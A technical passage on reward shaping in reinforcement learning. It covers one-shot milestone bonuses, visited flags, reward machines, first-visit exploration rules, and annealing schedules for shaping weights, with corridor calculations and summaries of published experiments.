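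In practice p depends on what the agent does. Only one entry per episode earns the bonus, so an agent that makes n laps has p = 1/(n + 1). Turning back looks attractive to an agent that always goes straight to G, because p is then 1, but looks bad once the agent makes five or more laps and p falls below 0.2. These effects balance at about four laps per episode, which would reduce the base return from 9.70 to about 8.95. Whether the agent settles there or swings between extremes depends on how fast it learns and how much it explores. The one-shot rule's bound on lost base return doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to policies that are close to optimal for the shaped reward, and this agent may never find one.

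Some algorithms are much less vulnerable. An agent that adds up two steps of actual reward before it bootstraps will count the trip from M to A and back as earning nothing. PPO usually blends estimates over many lengths, and with its common setting of λ = 0.95, the one-step estimate gets only 5% of the weight. Even at p = 1, the agent would then value stepping back at about 9.75 and go on to G. The bonus would have to exceed about 4 to mislead it in this corridor. A missing flag that ruins training with one algorithm can therefore go unnoticed with another.

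### Ways to store the history

A single flag is enough for one milestone. With k milestones, the designer has several choices.

| Record | Number of values | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One flag per milestone | 2ᵏ | combinations multiply |
| Counter | k + 1 | milestones must come in a fixed order |
| Running maximum | one per level of progress | progress must lie on a single scale |
| Reward machine | one per machine state | the history must fit a finite number of cases |
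| Recurrent memory | no fixed number | the agent has to learn what to remember |

Separate flags are the most general option for one-shot bonuses, because they allow the agent to reach the milestones in any order. Ten milestones give 1,024 combinations of flag values, and twenty give about a million. An agent that stores its estimates in a table has to learn about each combination separately. A neural network needs only one extra input per milestone and can generalise between combinations if it has enough varied experience.

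If the milestones come in a fixed order, a counter is enough. It starts at 0, and only reaching the next milestone earns a bonus and advances the counter, so ten milestones need eleven values. ADMIRE, a method that trains agents with milestone rewards, tracks progress with a pointer of this kind. The saving depends on the order being right. An agent that finds a shortcut to the fourth milestone gets no bonus for it until it has gone back for the first three.

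A running maximum suits rewards for new progress, like the Sonic reward for going further right than before. The agent needs to see both its current position and the furthest position it has reached, because moving right earns a reward only when it passes that record. The maximum can replace a separate flag for every position only because reaching position 60 implies having passed the first 59. In a level with 100 positions, the record can never be behind the current position, so there are 5,050 possible pairs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of separate flags.

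### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general way to write down rewards that depend on history. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of states U, one of which is the starting state. After each of the agent's moves, a labelling function detects relevant events, such as picking up a key. The machine's current state and these events determine the reward and the next machine state. (In the general version, each machine state selects a whole reward function instead of a number.)

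The corridor's machine has two states, which we can call "unpaid" and "paid", and an end state. It starts in "unpaid".

| Machine state | Agent enters M | Agent enters G | Any other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | reward 1, go to "paid" | reward 10, end | reward 0, stay |
| Paid | reward 0, stay | reward 10, end | reward 0, stay |

The visited flag is the state of this machine, which could be drawn as two circles joined by a single arrow from "unpaid" to "paid", labelled "enters M, reward 1". Each circle would also have a loop back to itself for moves that change nothing and an arrow to the end labelled "enters G, reward 10". The agent cannot earn the bonus twice because there is no arrow from "paid" back to "unpaid".

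The reward may depend on history over the environment's states S alone, but it is Markovian over the pairs S × U. Rens and Raskin prove that any strategy has the same expected value in the original problem as in this combined one. An agent can therefore act optimally if it remembers only the machine's state, and a designer can use any standard algorithm unchanged. *RM-VLM* (2026) still describes machine states as external memory for tasks of this kind.

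If k milestones can come in any order and each earns a bonus only once, a reward machine still needs 2ᵏ states. It needs fewer when the designer knows that some differences in history don't matter. A reward machine can also track a count that has a cap. For example, the Minecraft reward for up to 20 planks needs 21 values for planks. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an unlimited count would need infinitely many states, which rules out bonuses that shrink with every visit and never reach zero. Ordinary reward machines also produce fixed rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that are partly random.

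Because the agent can see how the machine works, it can also learn from moves it has not made. When an agent moves from A to M for the first time, it earns 1. The training program can look up what the same move would have earned in "paid", which is 0, and give the agent that experience too, so the agent learns from its first visit that a second will earn nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. They prove that tabular Q-learning with these experiences still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every combined state. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from moves the agent's current policy did not make, such as Q-learning, so it does not fit PPO directly.

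A designer who wrote the bonus already knows its machine, but an agent working with someone else's reward may be able to infer the machine by experiment. Rens and Raskin do this with L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown finite-state machine by testing how it responds to chosen sequences of inputs. Their method requires that the agent can restart the task at will. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that alternates between learning the machine and using it, returning to learning when a reward contradicts the machine learned so far.

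Recurrent memory requires the least work from the designer. A recurrent network passes an internal state from one step to the next, so it can in principle record that the agent has visited M. But it has to learn to record this from the rewards alone, whereas an explicit flag is correct from the first episode.

### Which parts of the agent need the flag

Many agents, including those trained with PPO, have an actor, which chooses actions, as well as a critic, and the two can have different inputs. In the original corridor, only the critic needs the flag. A is worth 10.80 before the agent receives the bonus and 9.80 after it, but an agent that starts at S should move right in every cell either way.

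*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses agents whose critic sees the full state during training while the actor sees less. It compares error bounds for this critic with those for a critic that sees only what the actor sees. The second critic's bound has an extra term for aliasing, which measures how far the agent's information about the hidden state falls short of what the full history would reveal. For example, if half of the agent's visits to A come before the bonus, the cell alone suggests a 50% chance that the flag is on, while the full history shows whether it is. The term is zero when the critic sees the true state.

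This also tightens the bound on how far the actor's policy falls short of the best policy available to it, since the actor learns from the critic's estimates. However, those estimates now depend on information the actor lacks, so the actor may fit them poorly, which can increase another error term. The proof covers critics that are linear functions of chosen features, not the deep networks that most current agents use, and it assumes that the critic receives the full state. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), more recent work extends the method to critics that receive any additional state information, which would include a visited flag alone.

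The critic needs both the flag and the actor's inputs. Lambrechts and colleagues note that earlier methods, which gave the critic the environment's state but not the actor's memory, produced biased updates.

Giving the flag only to the critic cannot help when the right action itself depends on the flag. Take the extended corridor, with a bonus of 1 at the far end:

D – Q – P – S – A – M – N – G

The optimal policy with shaping goes left from S to fetch the bonus, then comes back and goes right. An actor that sees only its current cell and always takes the same action there cannot do this, because if it goes left at Q to reach D, it will go left at Q again on the way back. Its best choice is to go straight to G. An actor that chooses at random could sometimes fetch the bonus and return, but it would waste many moves.

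In this case, the agent does the task better without the flag, because the detour that the flag makes possible lowers the base return by 0.57. The flag helps an agent maximise the reward it is given, so if that reward makes a detour worthwhile, the agent will get better at taking it. The designer still has to keep the bonus below its break-even value or take it back later.

### When the flag is missing at deployment

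Engineers normally discard the critic after training, so a flag that only the critic uses is no longer needed. If the actor uses the flag, the deployed system has to keep updating it. This is easy in a game, but a real robot may have no sensor that can confirm it has grasped an object, even if the simulator could set the flag directly.

If the designer trains an actor with the flag in the extended corridor and then leaves the input stuck at "off", the agent goes to D, as it learned to do when the bonus was still available. The flag does not change when it arrives, so after stepping right to Q it goes left to D again and never reaches G. If the input is stuck at "on", the agent goes straight to G and earns a base return of 9.70, which is more than it earned during training. "On" is therefore the better default, since it means that only the base reward is left to earn.

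This works only if the agent has practised with the flag on in the places it will encounter. In the extended corridor, the agent gets this practice because it passes through S on its way back from D. An agent that never returns to its starting area after collecting its bonuses would not get this practice there. The designer could provide it by starting some training episodes with the flags already on.

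An agent can depend strongly on such a record. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained PPO agents to explore mazes, giving them counts of how often they had visited each cell. They then gave the trained agents false counts that marked every cell except one as visited. The agents headed for that cell, following the counts even though these did not match where they had been.

### Experiments that supply the history

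This test was part of a larger study of SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), a method that gives the agent whatever information determines its exploration bonus. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on its first visit to each cell, this information is a map of visited cells, with one flag per cell. The researchers also tested a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The mazes had 32 by 32 cells, far too many for a table of every combination, so a second image-processing network processed the map of counts and passed a summary to the policy.

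In mazes without a goal, agents that saw the counts generally explored more of the maze than agents that trained on the same bonus without seeing them. In another maze, the goal took 75 coordinated moves to reach, and agents with no exploration bonus never reached it during training. Agents trained with PPO or A2C, a related actor-critic algorithm, came close to the best possible result only when they saw the counts. This was true whether the counts reset every episode or continued throughout training. Each condition had six training runs.

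The experiments also included PPO with an LSTM, a recurrent network that could in principle have learned to keep count by itself. It too came close to the best result only when given explicit counts. This is the study's most useful comparison for a designer choosing between a flag and a recurrent network.

SOFE did less consistently well on DeepSea, a grid task in which the agent has to choose "right" at every step to reach the goal. It was compared with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. On the largest grid, DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, scored an average of 0.42 with SOFE, against 0.10 for the best version of DeRL. But PPO and A2C with SOFE scored only 0.09 and 0.04, so seeing the counts is evidently not enough for every algorithm to do well on a hard exploration problem. On a smaller grid, the best DeRL agent scored 0.95 and the best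 SOFE agent scored 0.78.

The maze results are good evidence that supplying the history can help, but they do not show that the Markov property accounts for the whole gain. A map of visited cells is useful for searching a maze in any case, and the agents that received it also had a larger network. The researchers also did not measure exploits. To test the corridor calculation directly, one could give two agents the same one-shot milestone bonus, provide the flag to only one of them, and count how often each returned to a milestone it had already reached.

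### Experiments that leave the history to memory

Many researchers use history-dependent bonuses without including the history in the state. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for reaching states that are many steps away from everything it has already seen in the episode. They acknowledge that such a bonus turns an ordinary task into a POMDP, and that a value function based only on the current state might be biased. They do not measure the size of this problem and leave it to future research.

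The possible bias did not stop their agents from learning. On their hardest grid maze, the agents came close to the best possible result within 20 million steps, about half as many as the strongest competing method needed. Three design choices may explain this. The actor and critic networks included a GRU, another type of recurrent network, which could remember part of the episode. The researchers also used PPO with λ = 0.95, which limits the effect of one-step errors, and multiplied the bonus by only 0.01.

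In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen examined how much memory matters to agents with such bonuses. They trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, using PPO with either no exploration bonus or one of two bonuses that depend on the current episode. E3B gives a larger bonus for observations that differ from earlier ones, and NovelD gives a bonus only the first time an observation appears. The agents did not see the records used to compute the bonuses.

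In the first task, the agent had to find an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so the agent could succeed by remembering which steps were safe. In the second task, it had to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

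| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, E3B | Path, NovelD | Object, no bonus | Object, E3B | Object, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 18 | 50 | 92 | 86 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 19 | 50 | 98 | 94 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 30 | 86 | 76 | 91 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 53 | 49 | 91 | 79 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 59 | 76 | 97 | 98 |

On the path task, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, two newer networks, gained about 40 percentage points or more from the bonuses, while the older GRU and LSTM gained at most five. The researchers explain that exploring is useful here only if the network can remember a long path. On the object task, the agent needed to remember only one fact, and the bonuses brought most of the weaker networks up to the level of the stronger ones. The bonuses made almost no difference on a third task, where the agent saw a fixed sequence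 of symbols and had to repeat it backwards, because there was nothing to explore.

These tasks require memory even without a bonus, so the first row doesn't prove that episodic bonuses fail when the agent can't remember which ones it has already received. The experiment does show that adding a recurrent network is not a dependable substitute for a flag. Networks that all had memory and were trained in the same way differed by more than 40 points in how much they gained from the same bonus.

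The researchers also use reward machines to explain why a record of past rewards may not be enough. On the path task, the agent receives 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, so a machine with one state reproduces the reward exactly but contains no information about where the path is. Similarly, a visited flag records which bonuses remain but not the other facts the agent must remember for the task. When the researchers instead gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 75% and GatedDeltaNet 67% without any exploration bonus. This reward depended directly on remembering the path, so it trained the networks to remember it.

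Another variant rewarded the agent with about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a tile it already knew. Doing this forever would earn at most 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so the bonus did not change the optimal policy. Even so, the success rates of the five networks with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. Adding E3B raised RetNet and GatedDeltaNet to 55% and 62%. On the object task, a similarly small bonus had much less effect. A bonus too small to make an exploit optimal can still keep an agent from finding the goal, and calculating break-even values will not reveal this.

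## Experiments on paying only for the first visit

Designers who make a milestone bonus one-shot seldom train a second agent without the rule, so there is little direct evidence of how much it helps. Exploration bonuses provide better evidence because researchers who propose a new one usually run ablations, in which they remove one component and retrain the agent. Several of these methods include an episodic count, which records how many times the agent has visited each state in the current episode. Removing the count leaves the task, the network and the underlying bonus unchanged, but lets the agent receive the full bonus from the same state repeatedly.

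The results may not fully apply to hand-picked milestones. A designer places milestones at a few points on the way to the goal, whereas an exploration bonus can be available in any state. When repeat visits no longer earn an exploration bonus, the best remaining bonus is usually in an unvisited state nearby, so the rule also encourages the agent to explore. In the corridor, which has one milestone, the rule only removes the reward for going back.

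### RIDE with and without its visit count

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, rewarded agents for actions that change what they observe. A neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers, φ(s), and training encourages it to keep the features that the agent's actions can affect. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the distance between the two lists, divided by the square root of N(s′), the number of visits to s′ so far in the episode:

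‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

In one maze task, trained agents received an average bonus of 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for a step forward. Most exploration bonuses fade as the agent gets used to its surroundings, but this one does not, because opening a door changes the scene no matter how many doors the agent has opened before. Without the division, an agent could collect the bonus throughout every episode by moving back and forth between two very different neighboring states.

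The researchers tested this on MultiRoomN12S10, where the agent has 240 steps to get through twelve rooms whose layout changes every episode. Agents trained without the division never saw more than about 10 distinct states per episode during training, but with it the number rose to about 100. After training, the agent without the division went back and forth between two states, while the agent with it visited each state once on its way to the goal. Most studies report only how well the agent did, so this is unusually direct evidence that limiting repeat rewards can prevent an exploit.

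Entropy regularization, a term in the training objective that favours random choices of action, made the exploit less damaging. With this term but without the division, agents still solved the easier tasks, though with more training than full RIDE needed, and failed on the hardest one. Without either the term or the division, they settled on a poor policy or failed completely. Random actions could take an agent out of its loop, but this helped only if the agent then found the base reward. Agents rewarded by the episodic counts alone solved none of the tasks.

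Dividing the bonus by the square root of the visit count weakens the incentive to loop but does not remove it. Suppose the nth entry into M in the corridor earns 1/√n. At M, a lap reduces base return by 0.197, and the bonus for the next entry, the nth, is worth 0.99/√n. Laps therefore increase total return up to the 25th entry, so an optimal agent makes 24 laps before going on to G, and its base return from S falls from 9.70 to 5.99. If only the first entry earns a bonus, it makes no laps. Without discounting, the sum of the 1/√n bonuses is also unbounded, so the bound on lost base return from one-shot bonuses has no equivalent here.

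*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a related result for a bonus that shrinks with the square root of a count but still rewards repeats. In a problem with four possible observations, the agent can begin with an inspection, but if it has at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips it. A bonus meant to encourage exploration can therefore discourage an agent from gathering information, even when no base reward competes with it.

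### BeBold and the first-visit rule

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, used a stricter rule that pays only for the first visit to a state in each episode. They later published the method as NovelD. Its bonus is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0) if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

Here N counts visits over all of training, so the agent gets the most reward when it moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one.

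In large environments, the researchers estimate familiarity with random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change, for the observations the agent encounters. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. RND also uses this error directly as a reward for exploration.

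BeBold needs the first-visit rule partly because its bonus is never negative. Without that floor, an agent that stepped back into familiar territory would lose about as much as it had gained by stepping forward, much as in potential-based shaping. The researchers did not want to punish the agent for turning back, and performance fell when they removed the floor. But Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles because it was rewarded for progress and not punished for retreat. The first-visit rule removes the incentive for such loops without adding a penalty.

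Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of both adding and removing the rule. First, they added it to plain RND. The table shows the results on four tasks from MiniGrid, the collection of grid games that includes DoorKey. The scores are base rewards averaged over four training runs. Even a very good agent scores below 1 because the reward falls with the number of steps taken.

| Task | RND | RND with the first-visit rule | BeBold |
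|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 0.00 | solved | 0.93 |
| MultiRoomN7S8 | 0.00 | solved | 0.67 |
| KeyCorridorS5R3 | 0.00 | failed | 0.94 |
| MultiRoomN12S10 | 0.00 | failed | 0.65 |

The first-visit rule was enough to turn failure into success on the two easier tasks, but the harder ones also needed BeBold's measure of novelty. RIDE scored 0.65 on MultiRoomN12S10 with its milder division, so a stricter rule can't make up for a less suitable bonus. Removing the rule from BeBold lowered performance, though this result is shown only as a learning curve, without final scores.

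*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, which introduced the E3B bonus in 2022, found that RIDE, NovelD and AGAC all failed without the episodic count, although their inventors had not presented it as a central feature.

### Four bonuses under three rules

Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) made the most systematic comparison in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid tasks, combining four exploration bonuses with three rules for giving them. The bonuses were based on visit counts over all of training, RND, RIDE's measure of change, and ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state. Each bonus was either given in full every time, divided according to the episodic count as in RIDE, or given only on the first visit.

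The next table shows how many million training steps agents needed to reach the best possible average return on four of the tasks. Each cell lists the figures for full payment, division and first visit only, in that order. A figure such as ">30" means the agents had not reached that return when training stopped.

| Bonus | MultiRoom, ten small rooms | MultiRoom, seven larger rooms | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
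|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1.9 / 1.6 / >20 | >30 / 2.8 / 1.6 | >30 / 4.0 / 2.0 | >50 / 33.2 / 45.3 |
| RND | 7.8 / 1.7 / 1.4 | >30 / 3.6 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 4.3 / 4.8 | >50 / 18.5 / 21.2 |
| RIDE's measure | 5.3 / 2.3 / 3.3 | >30 / 4.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 6.6 / 5.1 | 39.7 / 30.9 / 32.1 |
| ICM | >20 / 1.7 / 1.9 | >30 / >30 / 2.1 | 8.0 / 5.3 / 4.7 | 34.0 / 19.1 / 20.7 |

Across the five tasks, giving the full bonus on every visit failed in eight of the twenty combinations of bonus and task. Dividing the bonus failed in one, as did giving it only on first visits. The difference was clearest in the seven larger rooms, where no bonus worked when given in full on every visit, but all four worked within about two million steps when given only on first visits. On ObstructedMaze, division was slightly faster than the first-visit rule for every bonus.

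Under the same rule for granting bonuses, ICM usually did better than RIDE's measure, although its results varied more. In the original RIDE experiments, only RIDE used the division, so some of its advantage over ICM probably came from the rule for granting bonuses.

The first-visit rule failed only on an easy task, the ten small rooms, which agents solved quickly when they received the full visit-count bonus. Each result rests on three training runs, so the failure may be due to chance. Another possible cause is that the agents had no recurrent memory and saw only a small area in front of them, so they often couldn't tell whether a state would still give a bonus. The rule helped in most cases despite this loss of the Markov property.

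Andres and colleagues varied the rule for awarding the bonus while hiding the visit record from the agents. In the maze experiments described earlier, Creus Castanyer and colleagues kept the bonus fixed and varied whether agents could see the record. Neither study varied both, so a designer can't learn from them how much more the first-visit rule would have helped if the agents had known which states they had already visited. RIDE's agents had a recurrent network, which may have let them remember some of those states, but RIDE's ablation changed only the bonus.

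Giving a bonus only for first visits also makes the total bonus smaller relative to the base reward, which might account for some of the improvement. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that controlled for this by scaling the bonuses to similar sizes. In a task where several agents had to coordinate their positions, the agents explored less efficiently without the episodic part of the bonus. With only the episodic part, they had no reason to look for arrangements they had not seen in earlier episodes. Each version had 11 training runs.

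### What counts as a first visit

NovelD's own rule would have had no effect in that task, because positions were continuous and nearly every step counted as a first visit. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a continuous space into cells and counting visits to each cell.

Researchers define a visit differently even in grid worlds. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) describes NovelD's count in terms of the agent's coordinates. According to *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), RIDE and NovelD take their counts from a full view of the grid, which can also include the agent's direction and whether it has picked up an object. Under the second definition, an agent that picks up a key and walks back through a room enters a new state at every step. This is useful if the key opens a door in that room, but it also gives the agent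 more ways to earn bonuses without making progress. Both definitions use information that the agent may not have.

Noise causes a similar problem, because a random change in the scene can make an old place count as new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that episodic counts prevent repeated rewards for duplicates but are inefficient in large, noisy environments. Bonuses based on similarity to earlier states need less memory, but they can give large rewards for noise early in an episode, when there are few states to compare against. Jiang and colleagues use this kind of bonus, and their method gives very little reward for near-duplicates.

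### Results from 2026

Recent experiments give only qualified support for episodic bonuses, but they mostly compare whole bonuses and do not isolate the effect of rewarding only the first visit. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) trained agents on a series of tasks and added an episodic count bonus during training only. Over 20 runs, the extra exploration did not consistently help agents transfer what they had learned to new tasks.

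Malegaonkar and colleagues found that a first-visit bonus may interfere less with a base reward that already guides the agent well. On their invisible-path task, they combined the reward for progress with either NovelD's first-visit bonus or E3B's graded bonus, which is given at every step. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Network | Progress reward only | With E3B | With NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
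| GRU | 31 | 18 | 26 |
| RetNet | 75 | 61 | 78 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 67 | 65 | 82 |

The researchers attribute the difference to NovelD's first-visit rule. That is plausible, but the two bonuses also measure novelty differently, and the researchers did not test a version of NovelD without the rule.

In another variant, the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and lost 1/128 for each step off the path. Without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew were safe. Adding NovelD raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate to 59%, although the bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty. Evidently, a small first-visit bonus can be enough to get an agent exploring, which makes it easier for a designer to keep the total bonus low.

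### One-time rewards without episodes

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tested a one-time bonus for reaching hand-picked milestones. Their agents learned over a single long life, without being reset to a starting position. In one task, the agent had to collect wood and metal and combine them into an axe. In another, it had to pick up an axe and catch a deer. Completing a task earned a reward of 100.

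The one-time scheme added 1 for picking up a needed object and subtracted 100 for dropping it. The researchers compared this with changing the training environment, for example by placing objects nearby at first or adding deer that walked towards the agent. Agents trained in the modified environments did better on the original tasks.

In two examples of failure under the one-time scheme, one agent picked up the metal, then repeatedly dropped it and picked it up again until time ran out, and the other picked up the axe and stood still. The researchers blame the bias that shaping introduces, but neither behaviour is optimal for the reward they describe. The first agent received a penalty of 100 for each drop and nothing for picking the metal up again. The second missed the reward of 100 for catching a deer.

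The penalty is a more likely cause than the one-time rule. It was a hundred times the bonus and as large as the reward for finishing. Agents in these tasks combine two objects by dropping one onto the other, so if the penalty applied to that drop, it cancelled the reward for making the axe. An agent that starts by acting at random will also drop things often, so it may learn that carrying objects leads to large losses.

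The agents also had no memory and no visited flag, and they learned with a form of Q-learning, which can easily go wrong when such a flag is missing. But misjudging a bonus of 1 would hardly explain why an agent kept incurring a penalty of 100. To find out whether the one-time rule did any harm, the researchers would have had to train another agent with the same penalty and the same bonus, but give the bonus for every pick-up.

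In a version of the axe-making task with walls, agents given the one-time reward covered the grid about as evenly during training as agents in the modified environments. Counting distinct states revealed the loop in RIDE's ablation, but an agent can travel widely and still fail to use what it picks up, which the count may not show.

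## Reducing the shaping weight to zero during training

Annealing phases the shaping term out during training, whereas a one-shot bonus stays in the reward until training ends. A designer can anneal without knowing which exploit the shaping term allows, or whether it allows any. But an exploit still increases the agent's total reward while the shaping weight w is large, so the schedule determines how much of training rewards the exploit.

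### Additive and mixed rewards

In the additive form, the agent trains on r + wF, and only the shaping term changes size. In the mixing form, it trains on

(1 − w)r + wF

so the base reward grows as the shaping term shrinks. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used the mixing form to teach simulated ants and humanoids to compete at racing, wrestling and penalty kicks. Winning a match was worth 1,000, but an agent that can't yet walk almost never wins by chance. The researchers therefore gave a reward at every step for basics such as moving forward and staying upright, and reduced its weight linearly to zero. In a typical run, the agents trained with it for only 10–15% of the time.

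Dividing the mixed reward by 1 − w turns it into r + (w/(1 − w))F without changing which policy is best. A mixing weight of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to an additive weight of 1, and a mixing weight of 0.9 to an additive weight of 9. At a mixing weight of 1, the base reward has no effect. A bonus that is harmless in the additive form can become exploitable in the mixing form. In the corridor, a repeatable bonus of 0.1 for entering M never makes shuttling worthwhile if the additive weight starts at 1 and falls, but with mixing it makes shuttling worthwhile until w drops below about 0.67.

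The two forms also differ in how the scale of the reward changes. With a bonus of 1, the return for the direct route from S to G falls from 10.69 to 9.70 in the additive form as w goes from 1 to 0. In the mixing form, it rises from 0.99 to 9.70. The critic has to follow this nearly tenfold rise even if the agent's behaviour never changes, and any setting that depends on the size of the rewards has a different effect late in training than early on.

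### How long a schedule rewards the exploit

In the corridor with a repeatable bonus, shuttling from M is worth 49.75w in the additive form, and going to G is worth 9.9. The two are equal when

w = 10(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.2

or, more exactly, 0.199. Above this critical weight, an optimal agent shuttles for ever, and below it the agent goes straight to G. A designer who halves the weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore does nothing to the optimal policy, even though the exploit now earns half as much.

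The next table compares four common schedules over 1,000 training updates, where k is the number of updates so far. The exponential schedule multiplies the weight at every update by a constant factor, which here brings it down to 0.01 by the end.

| Schedule | Weight after k updates | Shuttling is optimal until about update | Average weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − k/1000 | 801 | 0.50 | 0 |
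| Cosine | (1 + cos(πk/1000))/2 | 706 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Step | 1 for 500 updates, then 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.01^(k/1000) | 351 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The linear, cosine and step schedules apply the same average weight, but the linear schedule rewards the exploit for 300 updates longer than the step schedule. This is because it declines gradually, so the weight stays above the critical value for most of the run. The exponential schedule falls below that value soonest, but it gives the agent less than half as much shaping overall and never reaches zero.

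With mixing, the critical weight is 0.166, so a linear schedule rewards the exploit until update 834. Many designers also stretch the schedule over a large part of training. In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained simulated animals to fight while evolving their bodies. They mixed the rewards using a weight that fell linearly to zero, usually by the end of training or halfway through. In their racing task, training and the schedule both lasted 1,000 rounds, so the agents never trained on wins and losses alone. In their sumo task, the agents did so for the last 1,000 of 2,000 rounds.

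### Annealing a one-shot bonus or a potential

If the bonus is also one-shot, an optimal policy can lose at most wB of base return, where B is the bound at full weight. Halfway through a linear schedule in the original corridor, this limit is about 0.5, whereas with the repeatable bonus the optimal policy still loses all 9.70. The designer can therefore reduce a one-shot bonus slowly, keeping its guidance for longer without risking the task.

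Annealing also removes detours that lose more base return before those that lose less. In the extended corridor, with a one-shot bonus of 1 at the dead end D, the trip from S stops being worthwhile when w falls below 0.58, after about 420 updates of the linear schedule. The shorter detour from Q remains optimal until about update 811. It lasts longer than the loop does with a repeatable bonus at M, but it reduces base return by only 0.19.

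Potential-based shaping loses its guarantee if the weight changes at the wrong moment. Suppose the potential is 1 at M, and the agent enters M when the weight is 0.6 and leaves when it is 0.5. It receives 0.99 × 0.6 on entering and loses 0.5 one step later, so it keeps 0.099 after discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives a form that restores the cancellation:

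γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

Here the weight w is part of the potential, so the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arriving. If the designer changes w only between episodes, the ordinary formula is enough, because each episode has a single weight.

### What else has to follow the weight

The critic estimates future reward at the current weight, so its estimates become outdated whenever w changes. For an agent that keeps shuttling, the linear schedule lowers the true value of M by about 0.05 at each update. If the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the true value each time, its estimate stays about 0.45 too high, or nine updates behind. A step schedule makes the estimate too high by the full 49.75 at once, and the agent may keep shuttling until the critic corrects it.

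The designer can avoid most of this lag by training the critic to produce one estimate for base reward and another for shaping reward, both discounted. For a fixed policy, the total value is

V = V_base + wV_shaping

so the program can apply a new weight without retraining the critic. Shuttling from M has a base value of 0 and a shaping value of 49.75, and going to G has a base value of 9.9 and a shaping value of 0. At w = 0.1, the comparison is immediately 4.97 against 9.9. In Q-learning, both estimates must assume the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. If each used its own best action, the sum could describe an agent that goes to G and shuttles at the same time.

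Algorithms such as Q-learning often store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. If the buffer stores the combined reward, each reward keeps the shaping weight in use when the agent collected it. If the buffer covers the most recent 200 updates of the linear schedule and the program samples it evenly, the average weight in the sampled rewards is about 0.1 higher than the current weight, so shuttling looks optimal until update 901 instead of 801. Some rewards still include a bonus for 200 updates after the schedule reaches zero.

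The remedy is to store the components separately and recompute the sum:

```
when storing a step:    save state, action, next state, r, F
when training on it:    reward = r + w_now * F
```

For a one-shot bonus, the saved states should include the visited flag. If the algorithm sums rewards over several steps before bootstrapping, it should apply the current shaping weight to every step.

If the potential changes during training, a program that recomputes a stored reward must update the potentials of both states, because updating only one breaks the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that even correctly recomputed rewards give the critic a moving target. It suggests holding the potential fixed for a while and clearing the buffer before each change, although clearing it discards usable experience. The paper reports finding no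 controlled study that compares these options. PPO collects fresh experience for each round of updates, so it avoids outdated stored rewards, but its critic still lags behind the changing rewards.

Reward normalisation can cancel the schedule. Many programs divide a reward by a running estimate of its spread. If a program does this to wF on its own, halving w also halves the spread, and the normalised shaping reward soon returns to its old size. Normalising F first and then multiplying by w prevents this. Dividing the whole sum r + wF by its spread also prevents it, but the base reward may then grow as the shaping reward shrinks, as it does in the mixing form.

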